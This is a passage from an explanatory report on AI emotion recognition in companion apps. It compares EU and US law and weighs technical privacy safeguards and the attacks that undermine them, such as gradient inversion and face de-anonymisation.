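| Six months of entries that suggest depression | Probably, as health data |
| Her pulse, estimated from her skin | Probably, as health data |
| Her reactions to a party leader's speech | Yes, if they reveal her political opinions |

The AI Act excludes pain from its definition of emotion, so a camera system that detects only pain isn't an emotion recognition system under the Act, but its output is clearly health data under the GDPR. Detecting sadness even once brings a system under the AI Act's rules, but that single reading may get no special protection from the GDPR.

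### The argument about identification

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The AI Act uses nearly the same words but leaves out the part about identification. However, under Recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's definition.

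This creates a possible gap. Suppose a company turns each frame into eight emotion probabilities, as TANDE does, and never tries to recognise anyone. The probabilities can't identify a user. If biometric data must allow identification, the company could argue that its software doesn't use any. Then it wouldn't be an emotion recognition system, and the duty to give notice, the high-risk class and even the ban at work would not apply to it. Nora Santalu, a data protection lawyer in London, examines the ambiguities of the definition in *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act?*

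The argument probably fails. If it succeeded, the ban would miss most of the products it was written to cover, because emotion recognition rarely needs to identify anyone. The EDPS paper describes the technology as biometrics in which identification isn't a primary goal, and Recital 14 states that biometric data can allow the recognition of emotions. The Commission's draft on smartwatches also points to the wide reading, since heart rate is a poor way to identify people.

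The definition concerns data that allows identification, whether or not the company uses it that way, and the input to an emotion model often allows it. Chapariniya and colleagues found that facial movements alone can identify people. A tiny grey image might not allow identification, but a sharp face crop would.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the EU AI Act, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind it. The GDPR leaves a gap because it explicitly treats biometric data as a special category only when the purpose is to identify someone. A company that reads emotions from faces without identifying anyone can fall outside that category, and users then get the extra protection only if the inferences reveal another special category of data.

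### What have European regulators done so far?

Europe's best-known penalty for emotion recognition involved voice analysis. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €650,000. The bank had used software to estimate callers' emotions from recorded calls and decide whom to call back, without properly telling them. The authority rejected the bank's argument that its business interests justified the analysis. This reasoning didn't depend on whether the data was biometric, so it would easily apply to video too.

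In 2025 the Italian authority also fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal ground for using people's data, that its privacy notice was inadequate and that it had no effective age check. The case concerned chat rather than faces, but a provider that added a camera to such an app would have to correct the same faults and also justify using more sensitive data.

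### California's ban for employers

California has come closest to the European ban. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law forbids employers to use an AI-based workplace surveillance tool on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect data from their nervous systems, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). It covers public employers, including cities and the state universities. The text gives no start date, but Californian laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, from the law firm Wiley. AB 1883 would therefore take effect on 1 January 2027.

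The California law's definition of a surveillance tool covers employees' communications and activities as well as their biometric data, so software that infers mood from emails seems to count. In this respect California goes further than the EU. ABC News describes the law more narrowly, as a ban on using workers' biometric data to predict their emotions.

The Californian law is looser in other respects. An employer may still use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", but the law doesn't define what that includes. The exemption could be read as keeping ordinary safety cameras legal, or as letting an employer monitor drivers for anger if it calls this a safety measure. The EU's guidelines limit safety to life and health, but the Californian text has no such limit. A second exemption covers aircraft development and military, space and national security products, where an employer reasonably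 needs the tool to comply with federal law or a binding federal contract.

The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, but the text doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted one per employee, a company that monitored 200 people would owe at most $100,000. If it counted each day separately, the maximum would soon be far larger. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law and can ask a court to order the employer to stop. An earlier version would have let employees sue. Legislators removed that provision, along with bans on inferring workers' religion or disability and on analysing how they walk.

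Neither ban deals clearly with an employer that offers staff a companion app as a benefit. If the employer receives reports about employees' moods, it is hard to see how this differs from surveillance. If it only pays for the subscription, it can argue that it isn't using the tool on anyone. The European rule is broader because it covers emotion recognition in the workplace. An app intended for use at work could fall under it even if the employer never saw the results.

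### State laws that reach consumer products

AB 1883 doesn't protect people at home. General biometric and privacy laws cover consumer products, but they differ in what they protect and who can sue.

#### Illinois and Texas

The law companies fear most is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, because individuals can sue under it. A company must get a person's written release before collecting a "scan of face geometry", must publish a schedule for destroying the scan, and may not sell it. A person whose rights the company violated can claim $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless, without proving further harm. In 2024 the state limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method.

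Locating facial landmarks closely resembles scanning face geometry, but here too companies can argue that the data doesn't identify anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law didn't cover numerical "face signatures" because, on the evidence, they couldn't identify anyone. The same year, a federal court in Illinois allowed a lawsuit to proceed against HireVue, which had used software to analyse job applicants in video interviews but had since dropped facial analysis. A companion app that ties face data to a signed-in account would have a weaker defence than Meta, because Meta's case concerned people who had no account.

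Texas has a similar law, but individuals cannot sue under it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition in photographs. Like most large biometric cases, that one was about identifying people, so it is better evidence of what such a law can cost a company than of how a court would treat a mood score.

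Illinois also has a law that mentions emotions directly. Since August 2025, it has barred licensed therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, and companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional. It does not cover AI companions sold as friends, even if users talk to them about what they would discuss in therapy.

#### California and Washington

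California's Consumer Privacy Act is broader than the biometric laws. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes, which would probably cover a log of a user's moods. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that people can ask to see such inferences even when the company generated them itself. Users can also have their data deleted and stop its sale.

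Residents can also limit how a company uses "sensitive" information and still receive the same service and price, with some exceptions. The California State Assembly's privacy committee listed both rights in its analysis of AB 1883. But the law has the same problem as the GDPR because it treats biometric data as sensitive only if the company uses it to identify someone, and treats an emotion as sensitive only if it amounts to information about health.

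Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects vital signs and health information that a company derives from other data. It requires consent for uses beyond the service a person asked for, and it lets individuals sue. The act would probably cover an app that estimated a user's pulse from video of their skin.

### Two other approaches

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definitions after leaving the EU, so the same gap exists there. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a warning about emotion analysis in October 2022. A deputy commissioner said the office had yet to see a form of the technology that met data protection requirements. The warning did not ban the technology, but companies can infer from it how the regulator is likely to approach an investigation.

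China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats information as sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property, and companies need separate consent to handle it. The law gives biometric and health data as examples, but other data can also qualify. A record of a user's distress could therefore be sensitive even if it doesn't identify her face or reveal an illness. This approach avoids the European argument about definitions, but makes it less certain which data the law covers.

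Some rules for AI companions may push companies towards reading users' emotions. A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers of humanlike AI to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Providers can look for these signs in what people type, so neither requires a camera. But a company could cite such rules as a reason to collect more data, and a regulator would then have to ask whether facial data adds anything to the text.

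### One app in Berlin and Los Angeles

Suppose a large Californian company with no office in the EU sells a companion app to adults. The app sends video to the company's servers, runs a language model licensed from another firm and saves an emotion label beside each message. One user lives in Berlin and another in Los Angeles, and both use the app at home.

| Question | Berlin | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
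| Must the company tell the user that it reads her emotions? | Yes, by the first exposure | Its privacy notice must list the kinds of data it collects and why |
| Does it need consent first? | Probably, and explicit consent if the log reveals her health | Generally not, for an adult |
| Can she see and delete the labels? | Yes, with some exceptions | Yes, with some exceptions |
| Must it assess the system before launch? | Yes under the GDPR if the risk to her is high, and under the AI Act from December 2027 | Yes, under a new law on chatbots |
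| Could her employer use it to monitor her? | No, with medical and safety exceptions | Not once AB 1883 takes effect, with safety and defence exceptions |

The AI Act applies to a user in Berlin even though the company is in California, because the company sells the app in the EU. A pop-up before the first conversation could tell her that she is talking to an AI and that it reads emotions from her face. The GDPR also requires the company to tell her why it processes her data, how long it keeps the data, and the names or types of companies that receive it. General consent to the camera would be a weak basis for keeping a year of mood labels, and she must be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it.

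A national regulator would supervise the app under the AI Act because the language model comes from another firm. If the company or its corporate group had also built the model, the Commission's AI Office would generally supervise the app instead. Under the GDPR, the company would answer directly to Berlin's data protection commissioner because it has no main office in the EU that would make another country's authority the lead. The high-risk duties would begin in December 2027, unless the app's design stayed the same.

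In Los Angeles, the company can start the camera analysis after giving notice in a privacy policy that few people will read. It is then up to the user to ask for the inferences, delete them or limit their use. State agencies enforce most of these rights, since individuals can sue under the Consumer Privacy Act only over certain data breaches. She can also sue under the law on companion chatbots, but for failures such as not disclosing that the companion is artificial. ABC News also reports a law from September 2026 that requires chatbot operators to assess risks before launch. If she moved to Chicago, she could sue over face scans herself, provided a court accepted the app's landmarks as face geometry.

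The app might also score the face of a user's partner who walks into the frame. In Berlin, the company must inform him too. A pop-up that only the user saw does not do that, and she can't consent for him. In Los Angeles, he has the same rights as she does to ask for his data, but he would first have to know that the app had read his face. Because the company has no account in his name, it could reply that it can't tell which labels are his.

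## Which risks can technical safeguards reduce?

The company that accidentally scored a partner's face could have programmed the phone to crop out every face except the user's before the analysis began. No labels for the partner would then exist, so he would not need a right to see them. Good technical safeguards like this make misuse difficult or impossible, so people depend less on a company's promises. But each safeguard protects certain people from certain others, and a company can truthfully call its system "encrypted" or "on-device" while keeping a log of its users' emotions on its servers.

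### Keeping the video on the phone

With on-device processing, the app runs the emotion model on the user's phone or computer and doesn't upload the video. This protects the footage from hackers who break into the company's servers, employees who might watch it, and anyone who later asks the company to hand it over. It also keeps background details, such as a pill bottle on a table, out of the company's files.

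Emotion models can be small enough to run easily on a phone. *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares six such networks, with 0.2 to 2.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Vision-language models are often thousands of times larger, so a company that uses one to analyze video will usually send the frames to a server.

Even if the video stays on the phone, the results may be uploaded. An app that, like TANDE, analyses five frames a second and gives each frame one of eight labels would produce 9,000 labels in a half-hour conversation. At three bits per label, the log would take up about 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 8.3 gigabytes for the uncompressed frames at 640 by 480 pixels. If the app uploaded only the log, more than 99.9999% of the data would stay on the phone, and the company could truthfully advertise that video never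 leaves the device.

Suppose the user talks about her brother in the nineteenth minute. Of the 300 labels from that minute, 200 are "sad", compared with about 20 in a typical minute. Anyone who has the log and the text of the conversation can find the passage with a simple search. She may not have been sad, but the log will look convincing.

Shrinking the log gives only limited privacy protection. With one label a minute, there would be 30 entries and the nineteenth would still stand out, while a single line reading "sad about her brother" would reveal the most.

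To protect the user, the app has to keep the emotion label on the phone too. It could use the label to choose the avatar's expression, which the phone draws itself, and delete the label a second later. Keeping the label on the phone is harder if it is supposed to change the wording of the replies, because a language model on a server then has to receive it, as OpenAI's did in TANDE. The company would have to run the language model on the phone as well, or use the label only for the avatar's expression and base the replies on the user's words alone.

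The user still depends on the company's software. An update could start uploading frames, and few people would notice. *Meta-Guardian* (2025) describes an early attempt at a separate check, an on-device application that aims to limit how much facial data leaks from mixed-reality headsets.

### Learning from users without collecting their recordings

Companies also want recordings of users to improve their models. Federated learning lets them use the recordings without collecting them. The server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone tries the model on its own recordings and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. The phone sends back only the gradient. The server averages the gradients g from K phones and adjusts the parameters w by a small step η:

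w(new) = w − η × (g(1) + … + g(K)) / K.

A gradient can reveal the image it was computed from. Suppose a network layer turns an input x into z = Wx + b, where W and b are parameters. If L is the error, the gradient for row i of W is (∂L/∂z(i)) × x, and the gradient for the matching entry of b is ∂L/∂z(i). Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If x is a photograph of the user's face, a server that receives both gradients can recover the photograph.

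This simple division fails when a phone averages its gradient over many frames, because the result blends them. It also fails for convolutional layers, which many image networks use. Attackers can instead start with a random picture and adjust it until its gradient matches the one the phone sent. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists newer attacks that recover data from large batches or accumulate leaks over several rounds of training. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack on certain convolutional layers can succeed with fewer than 5% of the constraints that researchers had thought necessary. It is less clear how much of this would work against a real service. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*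 (2025) points to a gap between controlled demonstrations and realistic deployments.

The protection federated learning offers also depends on who the attacker is. Guo, Wang and Qu (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, distinguish a server that follows the rules but studies the gradients from one that alters the model to extract more information. The provider of a companion app runs the server, so users are less protected from the provider than from outside attackers. Federated learning also covers only training, so the app can still estimate users' emotions and store every result.

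#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the result of a calculation. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's recordings, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any particular trained model. The parameter ε sets this limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding it. With ε = 0.1, including one person can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is almost no guarantee. Developers typically achieve differential privacy by capping each person's influence on the gradient and adding random noise. A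 smaller ε usually makes the model less accurate.

Differential privacy limits what anyone examining a trained emotion recognition model can learn about the individuals whose recordings trained it. It does little for the person currently on camera, because an empathic AI system is useful only if its output depends on that person's face, and differential privacy requires output that hardly depends on any one person.

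A phone could add noise to a user's emotion labels before sending them, but this can make individual labels too unreliable to guide a reply without hiding a repeated one. With eight labels, the standard method sends the actual label with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 7) and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. For ε = 1, it sends the actual label only 28% of the time. But if every actual label in a minute is "sad" and the company receives 300 noisy labels, it can expect about 84 "sad" labels and 31 of each alternative, so it can still tell what the software read. The values of ε add up across labels, so after 300 labels the formal guarantee is ε = 300, which offers no meaningful protection.

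Noise works much better for statistics. If 100,000 phones each send one noisy label a month, the company can estimate how many users seemed sad, and each user can plausibly deny her own label.

#### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It protects the user from people who intercept her video on the way to the server or steal a disk it is stored on, but not from the provider if the provider holds the key, which it normally needs to analyse the video.

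When a company only needs to store data, the user can hold the encryption key. An app could keep her mood history on its servers, encrypted so that she could move it to a new phone but the company's staff couldn't read it. Some cryptographic methods also let a server compute on data it can't read. They add so much computation that they suit a small emotion classifier better than a large language model composing a live reply, which is where the provider wants to use the detected emotion.

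Disguising a face without a secret key protects it much less. Some login systems send the server an altered version of the face, meant to let it recognise the user without showing what she looks like. In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recover standard face-recognition features from these altered versions, then generated new portraits from the features. Across the three systems they tested, Amazon's face-matching service accepted 74.9% to 99.6% of the portraits as the original person.

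### Disguising the face but keeping the expression

If a company must store or share video, it can try to remove the identity and keep the emotion. Blurring, the obvious method, works badly, as Xu, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues (2024) show in *Facial Expression Recognition with Controlled Privacy Preservation and Feature Compensation*. They treated clips of 91 actors from CREMA-D in several ways and measured how often software recognised the emotion and the actor. They then simulated an attack by training a network on pairs of treated and original clips to restore the faces, and repeated the identity test.

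| Treatment | Emotion recognised | Actor identified | Actor identified after restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 100% | not applicable |
| Light blur | 77.8% | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Heavy blur | 21.0% | 2.2% | 72.5% |
| Another person's face swapped in | 65.0% | 3.7% | 41.9% |
| Only the movement between frames | 16.3% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| The method of Xu and colleagues | 78.8% | 2.0% | 5.7% |

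Guessing would give about 17% for emotion and 1.1% for identity. Heavy blur looked safe until someone tried to undo it.

The researchers' own method relies on the idea that identity lies mostly in the slowly changing, coarse parts of a video and expression in the fast, fine ones. It splits the video into these two parts and trains a separate network on each to make an identity recogniser fail. Another network then strengthens the cues to expression in the recombined video.

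The method reduced accuracy by about eight percentage points on average. Accuracy for anger rose slightly, from 91.7% to 93.6%, but accuracy for sadness fell from 80.8% to 40.9%. A companion app that adopted the method could therefore report 79% accuracy overall while failing to recognize sadness in most of its sad users.

The privacy result is also more fragile than it looks, because the recogniser in the identity test had learned only from untreated clips, and even the attacker's network was designed to rebuild the original picture before passing it on. A more direct attack is to retrain the recogniser on the disguised pictures. Guo and colleagues' FaceLinkGen attack does this for photographs altered to look familiar to friends but confuse face-recognition software. A frozen standard model computes the correct features from each original photograph, and a copy of it learns to produce the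 same features from the disguised version. After training on 2,048 images of 1,024 people, the attack ranked the right person first in 48.4% to 89.6% of searches, depending on the disguise.

Many disguises fail even against face recognisers that have not been retrained. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods on 99,928 photographs against three modern recognisers. With the recognisers set to mistake one pair of strangers in 1,000 for the same person, three methods hid 93% to 96% of faces, seven hid at most 27%, and two hid none. The researchers also ran other software on each face before and after the change and scored how well the answers agreed, with 1 meaning they were the same.

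| Method | Faces hidden | Expression | Micro-expression | Gaze | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM (faint noise) | 93–96% | .79 | .81 | .94 | .62 |
| TI-DIM (faint noise) | 93–96% | .74 | .72 | .92 | .42 |
| CIAGAN (a new, generated face) | 93–96% | .53 | .57 | .75 | .25 |
| WeakenDiff (the face redrawn by an image generator) | under 1% | .87 | .66 | .92 | .19 |
| Adv-Makeup (make-up added around the eyes) | none | .97 | .92 | .97 | .93 |

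Wei and colleagues treat a low score in the last four columns as a loss because they want disguised video to stay useful for research and telehealth. A companion's user may prefer a low score. With TIP-IM, the best method overall, software that can no longer identify the user can still read her expression and gaze. TIP-IM was also among the targets of the FaceLinkGen attack.

Celona, Bianco and Schettini (2026), in *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism*, replace the head in a photograph with an invented one that keeps more of the original expression. The earlier program they built on lost the expression because it positioned the new head with only seven points, covering the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. They use 68 facial landmarks instead, then copy the original lighting and adjust the new skin to the average colour of the old. They worked with still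 photographs. Applying the colour step to every frame of a video might carry over the tiny colour changes that reveal a pulse, though nobody seems to have tested this.

These methods protect people from strangers who obtain the footage, such as contractors who label it or thieves. They don't protect signed-in users from the provider, and they deliberately leave emotions readable.

### Removing sex, age or identity from the features

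A provider may store a network's features instead of the picture, and those features can reveal attributes that the network never needed. Adversarial training tries to remove them. One network E turns the picture into features, a second network C predicts the emotion from them, and a third network A, the adversary, tries to predict, say, the person's sex. The developer trains all three together towards

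min over E and C, max over A: L(emotion) − λ × L(sex),

where each L is a prediction error. The adversary works to reduce its error, while E works to increase it without harming the emotion prediction. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up.

*An adversarial learning framework for preserving users' anonymity in face-based emotion recognition* (2020) used adversarial learning to hide who the user is. *Learning Emotional-Blinded Face Representations* (2020) did the reverse, training face-recognition features that contain little information about expression. Software recognised expressions from these features much less accurately, while identity checks became only slightly less accurate. A company that uses faces only for logging in could adopt this method today and stop holding information about feelings that it doesn't need.

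E learns to beat one particular adversary, but an attacker can train a new one. Xu and colleagues included a method of this type in their comparison. The recogniser still identified the actor in 33.0% of clips, or 46.2% after restoration, and the method recognised the emotion in 71.8%. Freezing the identity recogniser while the other networks trained gave much better results than training it alongside them.

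*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) avoids the contest altogether. It deals with general image encoders such as CLIP, which developers didn't train to recognise people but which do so anyway. The method finds the directions in the features along which individuals differ most, collects them in a matrix U, and subtracts them:

x′ = x − UUᵀx.

For CLIP, the method removes 192 of 512 directions. This kind of subtraction removes only what a linear test can detect, so an attacker with a more flexible model may still find traces. None of this helps much if the provider already knows the user's sex and age from her account.

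### Sending points instead of pictures

A simpler approach is to discard the image and keep only the geometry of the face. *A Privacy-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Facial Emotion Recognition* reduces each frame to 1,486 numbers. These are the coordinates of 478 three-dimensional points and 52 blendshapes, which are values between 0 and 1 that measure how far each part of the face has moved, such as the left corner of the mouth. The researchers trained six networks on these numbers, using clips of actors, and tested them on actors who were not in the training data.

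The best geometric network recognised 58.1% of emotions, compared with 52.0% for a much larger network that used the pictures. For sadness, the figures were about 48% and 32%. Using geometry instead of pictures may therefore not reduce accuracy, though the comparison somewhat favours geometry. The picture network was first trained on general photographs, and the researchers retrained only its final layers. They also used artificially varied training examples only for the geometric networks. Results for both kinds of network varied by about six percentage points between groups of actors.

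Reducing video to facial points removes the room and the skin, and with the skin the pulse that can be read from it, but the person can still be identified. In *FacialMotionID*, Castro, Hanisch and colleagues (2025) recorded 116 people wearing headsets that convert facial movement into blendshapes, the numbers used to animate an avatar. From blendshapes alone, software identified the right person up to 98% of the time and recognised expressions that people made on request with up to 86% accuracy. The 98% comes from an easy test, in which training and test recordings could come from the same session, but people remained identifiable across sessions and types of headset.

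The software also doesn't need much footage. In Chapariniya and colleagues' study of video calls, cutting clips from thirty seconds to ten lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so shortening stored clips would hide very little.

A provider can compute emotions from stored landmarks at any later time, as it can from a log of action units, so a landmark file is closer to video than to a log of emotion labels.

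### What have engineers tried to protect?

Most of these methods protect the recording but don't hide the emotion, and this pattern extends beyond the examples given here. *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms* (Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi, 2025) searched mainly two large databases of computing research for work from 2019 to 2024. From 3,815 papers on the ethics of emotion recognition, it selected 62 (61 according to one passage) that used a technical method to protect privacy. The papers covered speech, brain signals and other inputs as well as faces.

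| What the papers did | Papers out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Called the input data sensitive | 39 |
| Tried to stop the input data from leaking | 33 |
| Treated privacy as data security | 21 |
| Treated privacy as protecting private information | 14 |
| Treated privacy as an obstacle to collecting enough data | 13 |
| Reflected on the nature of the emotion inferences | 6 |
| Set out to block emotion recognition itself | 2 |

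Of the 33 papers about leaks, 19 used federated learning. Of the six that considered the inferences, three discussed the risk that companies could use them to exploit or manipulate people, and four discussed how private people's feelings are. Only one paper included a study with users. Its approach to recognizing drivers' emotions used information such as traffic and weather instead of faces and voices, and let drivers choose which personal data to add.

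The counts support the claim that the field has neglected inferences, but researchers who don't discuss them don't necessarily consider them harmless. An engineer who publishes a better way to encrypt video may have left that problem to someone else. Chowdhary and colleagues are sometimes rather quick to conclude what researchers believe from what their papers omit.

### Can users block the reading?

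The two papers on blocking emotion recognition both describe altering the recording before the software receives it. Low and colleagues changed facial images to keep software from recognising micro-expressions. Testa and colleagues added noise to speech to keep software from recognising emotion in the voice. There is little evidence that micro-expressions reveal hidden feelings, but a user may still want to prevent a system from recording a doubtful guess about their emotions.

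The usual way to build such a tool is to look for a change δ to the picture x that a person will hardly notice but that alters the software's output f as much as possible:

maximise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x), while keeping the size of δ below ε,

where ε is now a limit on how visible the change may be. To find δ, the tool needs a model f to practise on, and it may fail against a different one.

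The review doesn't report whether either tool works against newer models, so the best evidence comes from similar tools that hide identity. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, two basic noise methods hid only 8% of faces from current recognisers. A third tool, which its developers had tuned against four older recognisers, also worked poorly against others. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) concludes that methods of this type can't reliably protect faces in photographs.

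The protection on a video is also fixed once the user sends it, while attacks can keep improving. A blocking tool has to be public for people to use it, so a company can run it on thousands of ordinary photographs and train a model on the results, as in the FaceLinkGen attack. A vision-language model can also draw on the room, the person's posture and their words, which altering the face doesn't conceal.

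Computer users can put a filter between the camera and the app, but phones rarely allow this. A classifier misled by a filter still has to output a label, so a tool that turns "sad" into "angry" hides the user's sadness but creates a false record. Providers could avoid this by offering a setting that produces no label. Without such a setting, users can cover the lens, which blocks any current or future model that depends on the picture, although the microphone and text will still reveal a good deal.

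### Is better engineering enough?

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical methods can address some privacy problems but leave important ones unsolved, and they want developers to stop relying on these methods as their main solution. They argue that federated learning works only if the whole industry complies. Differential privacy protects the people who contribute data, but a company or police force can still use the resulting model on everyone else. Synthetic data, which a program generates, still derives from real people and can be used to avoid asking for their consent. None of the three methods addresses the concerns of people who don't want a machine to read their feelings at all.

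The strongest objection to the review is that it covers what researchers chose to build, which says little about what engineers could build. An app can compute an emotion label on the phone, use it for one change in the avatar's face and then erase it. It can also store a mood history that only the user can open. Both measures protect the inferred emotion by technical means alone. They also work where rules are weakest, because people can rarely tell when a company has used emotion data to harm them. Once the label is erased, no employer can obtain it and no new owner of the company can sell it.

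The case for technical safeguards seems strong for some products. A robot that analyses faces on board and stores nothing protects its owner's privacy better than any privacy policy could. For such products, the advice to stop treating technical methods as the main answer goes too far.

Technical safeguards can't protect privacy on their own, because companies decide whether to use them. Two companies could ship the same emotion model on the same phone, with one erasing each emotion label after use and the other uploading 9,000 labels overnight. A company that profits from the stored labels has a reason to choose the second design, and users can't easily find out which one they have. Even the first design analyzes the face of a partner who walks past, unless the company chooses to prevent it.

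## What should a service provider do before reading users' emotions?

A company can choose not to compute an emotion label at all, instead of erasing it after use. Outside workplaces and schools, the law mostly leaves that choice to the company. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), a guide for people who build or use these systems, advises developers to consider why they want to automate the task before they build anything.

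### Four approaches

Bryant and Howard's *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions* compares four policies for robots that could read faces. Under "ethical non-use", the robot doesn't analyse expressions. Under "visible cue perception", it may register a smile but may not conclude that the person is happy. Under "necessary informed consent", it reads expressions only after the person has explicitly agreed, perhaps for a therapy session but not for the rest of the day. Under "contextual appropriateness", designers work out in advance, with psychologists, lawyers and ethicists, when reading is acceptable, and the robot follows those rules without asking each time.

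Bryant and Howard then rate four privacy risks for each policy.

| Risk | Non-use | Visible cues | Consent | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of privacy | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Algorithmic bias | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Data misuse | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Mismanaged consent | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The researchers present visible cue perception as a middle ground, but it has more medium ratings than either policy that allows inferences about emotion. One reason is that a company can use a log of smiles as a stand-in for mood. The consent ratings look good partly because the researchers assume that the company obtains real consent and respects it, which is the point in dispute.

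Their main argument against not using emotion recognition is that people may find a robot that ignores faces socially inept. That is a real drawback for a robot like the familiar, which doesn't speak and has little else to respond to. It matters less for a companion that talks, because it can already learn a good deal from the user's words. Brun and colleagues' chatbot gained more trust by adapting to typed messages alone.

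Visible cue perception is harder to follow than it sounds. If an avatar looks concerned whenever the user frowns, its designers have decided that a frown means trouble, even if the code contains no label for sadness. Bryant and Howard regard contextual appropriateness as more of an aspiration than a current ability of robots, but a company can still write its own rules for it.

### Companies that stopped

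HireVue sells software for video job interviews. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company stated that 10% to 30% of a candidate's score came from facial expressions and the rest from language. In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments early in 2020. It explained that language analysis had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value.

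EPIC (2021) notes that it had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, a year before HireVue's announcement, arguing that the assessments were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. It also quotes HireVue as saying that the technology "wasn't worth the concern". The complaint and the technology's limited value may both explain the decision, since a company has little reason to defend a feature that adds almost nothing to its product.

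Hirevue now scores interviews from the transcript alone and ignores expressions, eye movement and the background. Its scores correlate at .69 with those of expert human raters across 99,411 answers. The company still judges candidates in other ways, selling games that measure personality and "Emotional Intelligence".

In June 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced the end of face analysis features that purported to infer emotion, age, gender and several other attributes. The company cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across uses, regions and groups of people. It closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

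Microsoft made an accessibility exception for *Seeing AI*, an app that describes the world to blind people. The app can report the approximate age and emotion of someone nearby. That person may not have agreed to this, but the app gives a blind user roughly the information a sighted person would get from a glance.

Microsoft's customers don't have the same freedom. The April 2025 version of its code of conduct forbids them to infer emotional states from facial expressions, facial movements or speech patterns, but allows visible cue perception, such as detecting a smile or a frown. The code also covers the language models that Microsoft hosts, so a start-up that asked one of these models whether a user looked sad would break its contract. It is less clear whether the start-up could send the model an emotion label that other software had computed.

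Other suppliers still sell emotion readings despite these withdrawals. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* requires commercial customers to follow The Hume Initiative's ethical guidelines. The document also advises customers to find out how people express an emotion in the setting where the product will run, since anger sounds different on a football field than on a customer service call.

### Asking the user

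The simplest alternative to reading a user's emotions is to ask about them. Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues show why in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, using two versions of a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams. A program that saw only her face would probably label it "anger". The wider picture shows her celebrating a victory with a fist pump, which suggests excitement. The researchers argue that a program could not know how she felt from either version without asking her. Even her own answer might depend on the wording of the question and how well she remembered the moment.

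Asking users how they feel also leaves them in control of what they disclose. But questions interrupt a conversation, and they don't help someone with advanced dementia. Direct comparisons between companions that ask about emotions and companions that infer them are hard to find. The indirect evidence favours asking, since in El-Tawil and colleagues' unscripted recordings the models' estimates of arousal were almost unrelated to what speakers reported.

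### Consent, and a service that survives refusal

A service provider should ask for consent to emotion reading separately from consent to use the camera. A user who turns on her camera to show an AI companion her new haircut hasn't agreed to have her mood estimated. The request should also state what the emotion reading is for, because a user may want a more expressive avatar without wanting a long-term record of her moods.

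Cao and colleagues suggest letting people set their preferences for a single session, for one kind of conversation, or as a general default. If a chatbot needs more information, they want it to explain why, let the user decline, and continue with less specific information if possible. An AI companion could likewise explain why it wants to use the camera and, if the user declines, rely on their words instead.

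Many people will keep the camera off if they can. In the mood experiment by Moulds and colleagues, about one volunteer in six refused to go on camera. If a companion works badly without a camera, these users have to choose between their privacy and the help they came for.

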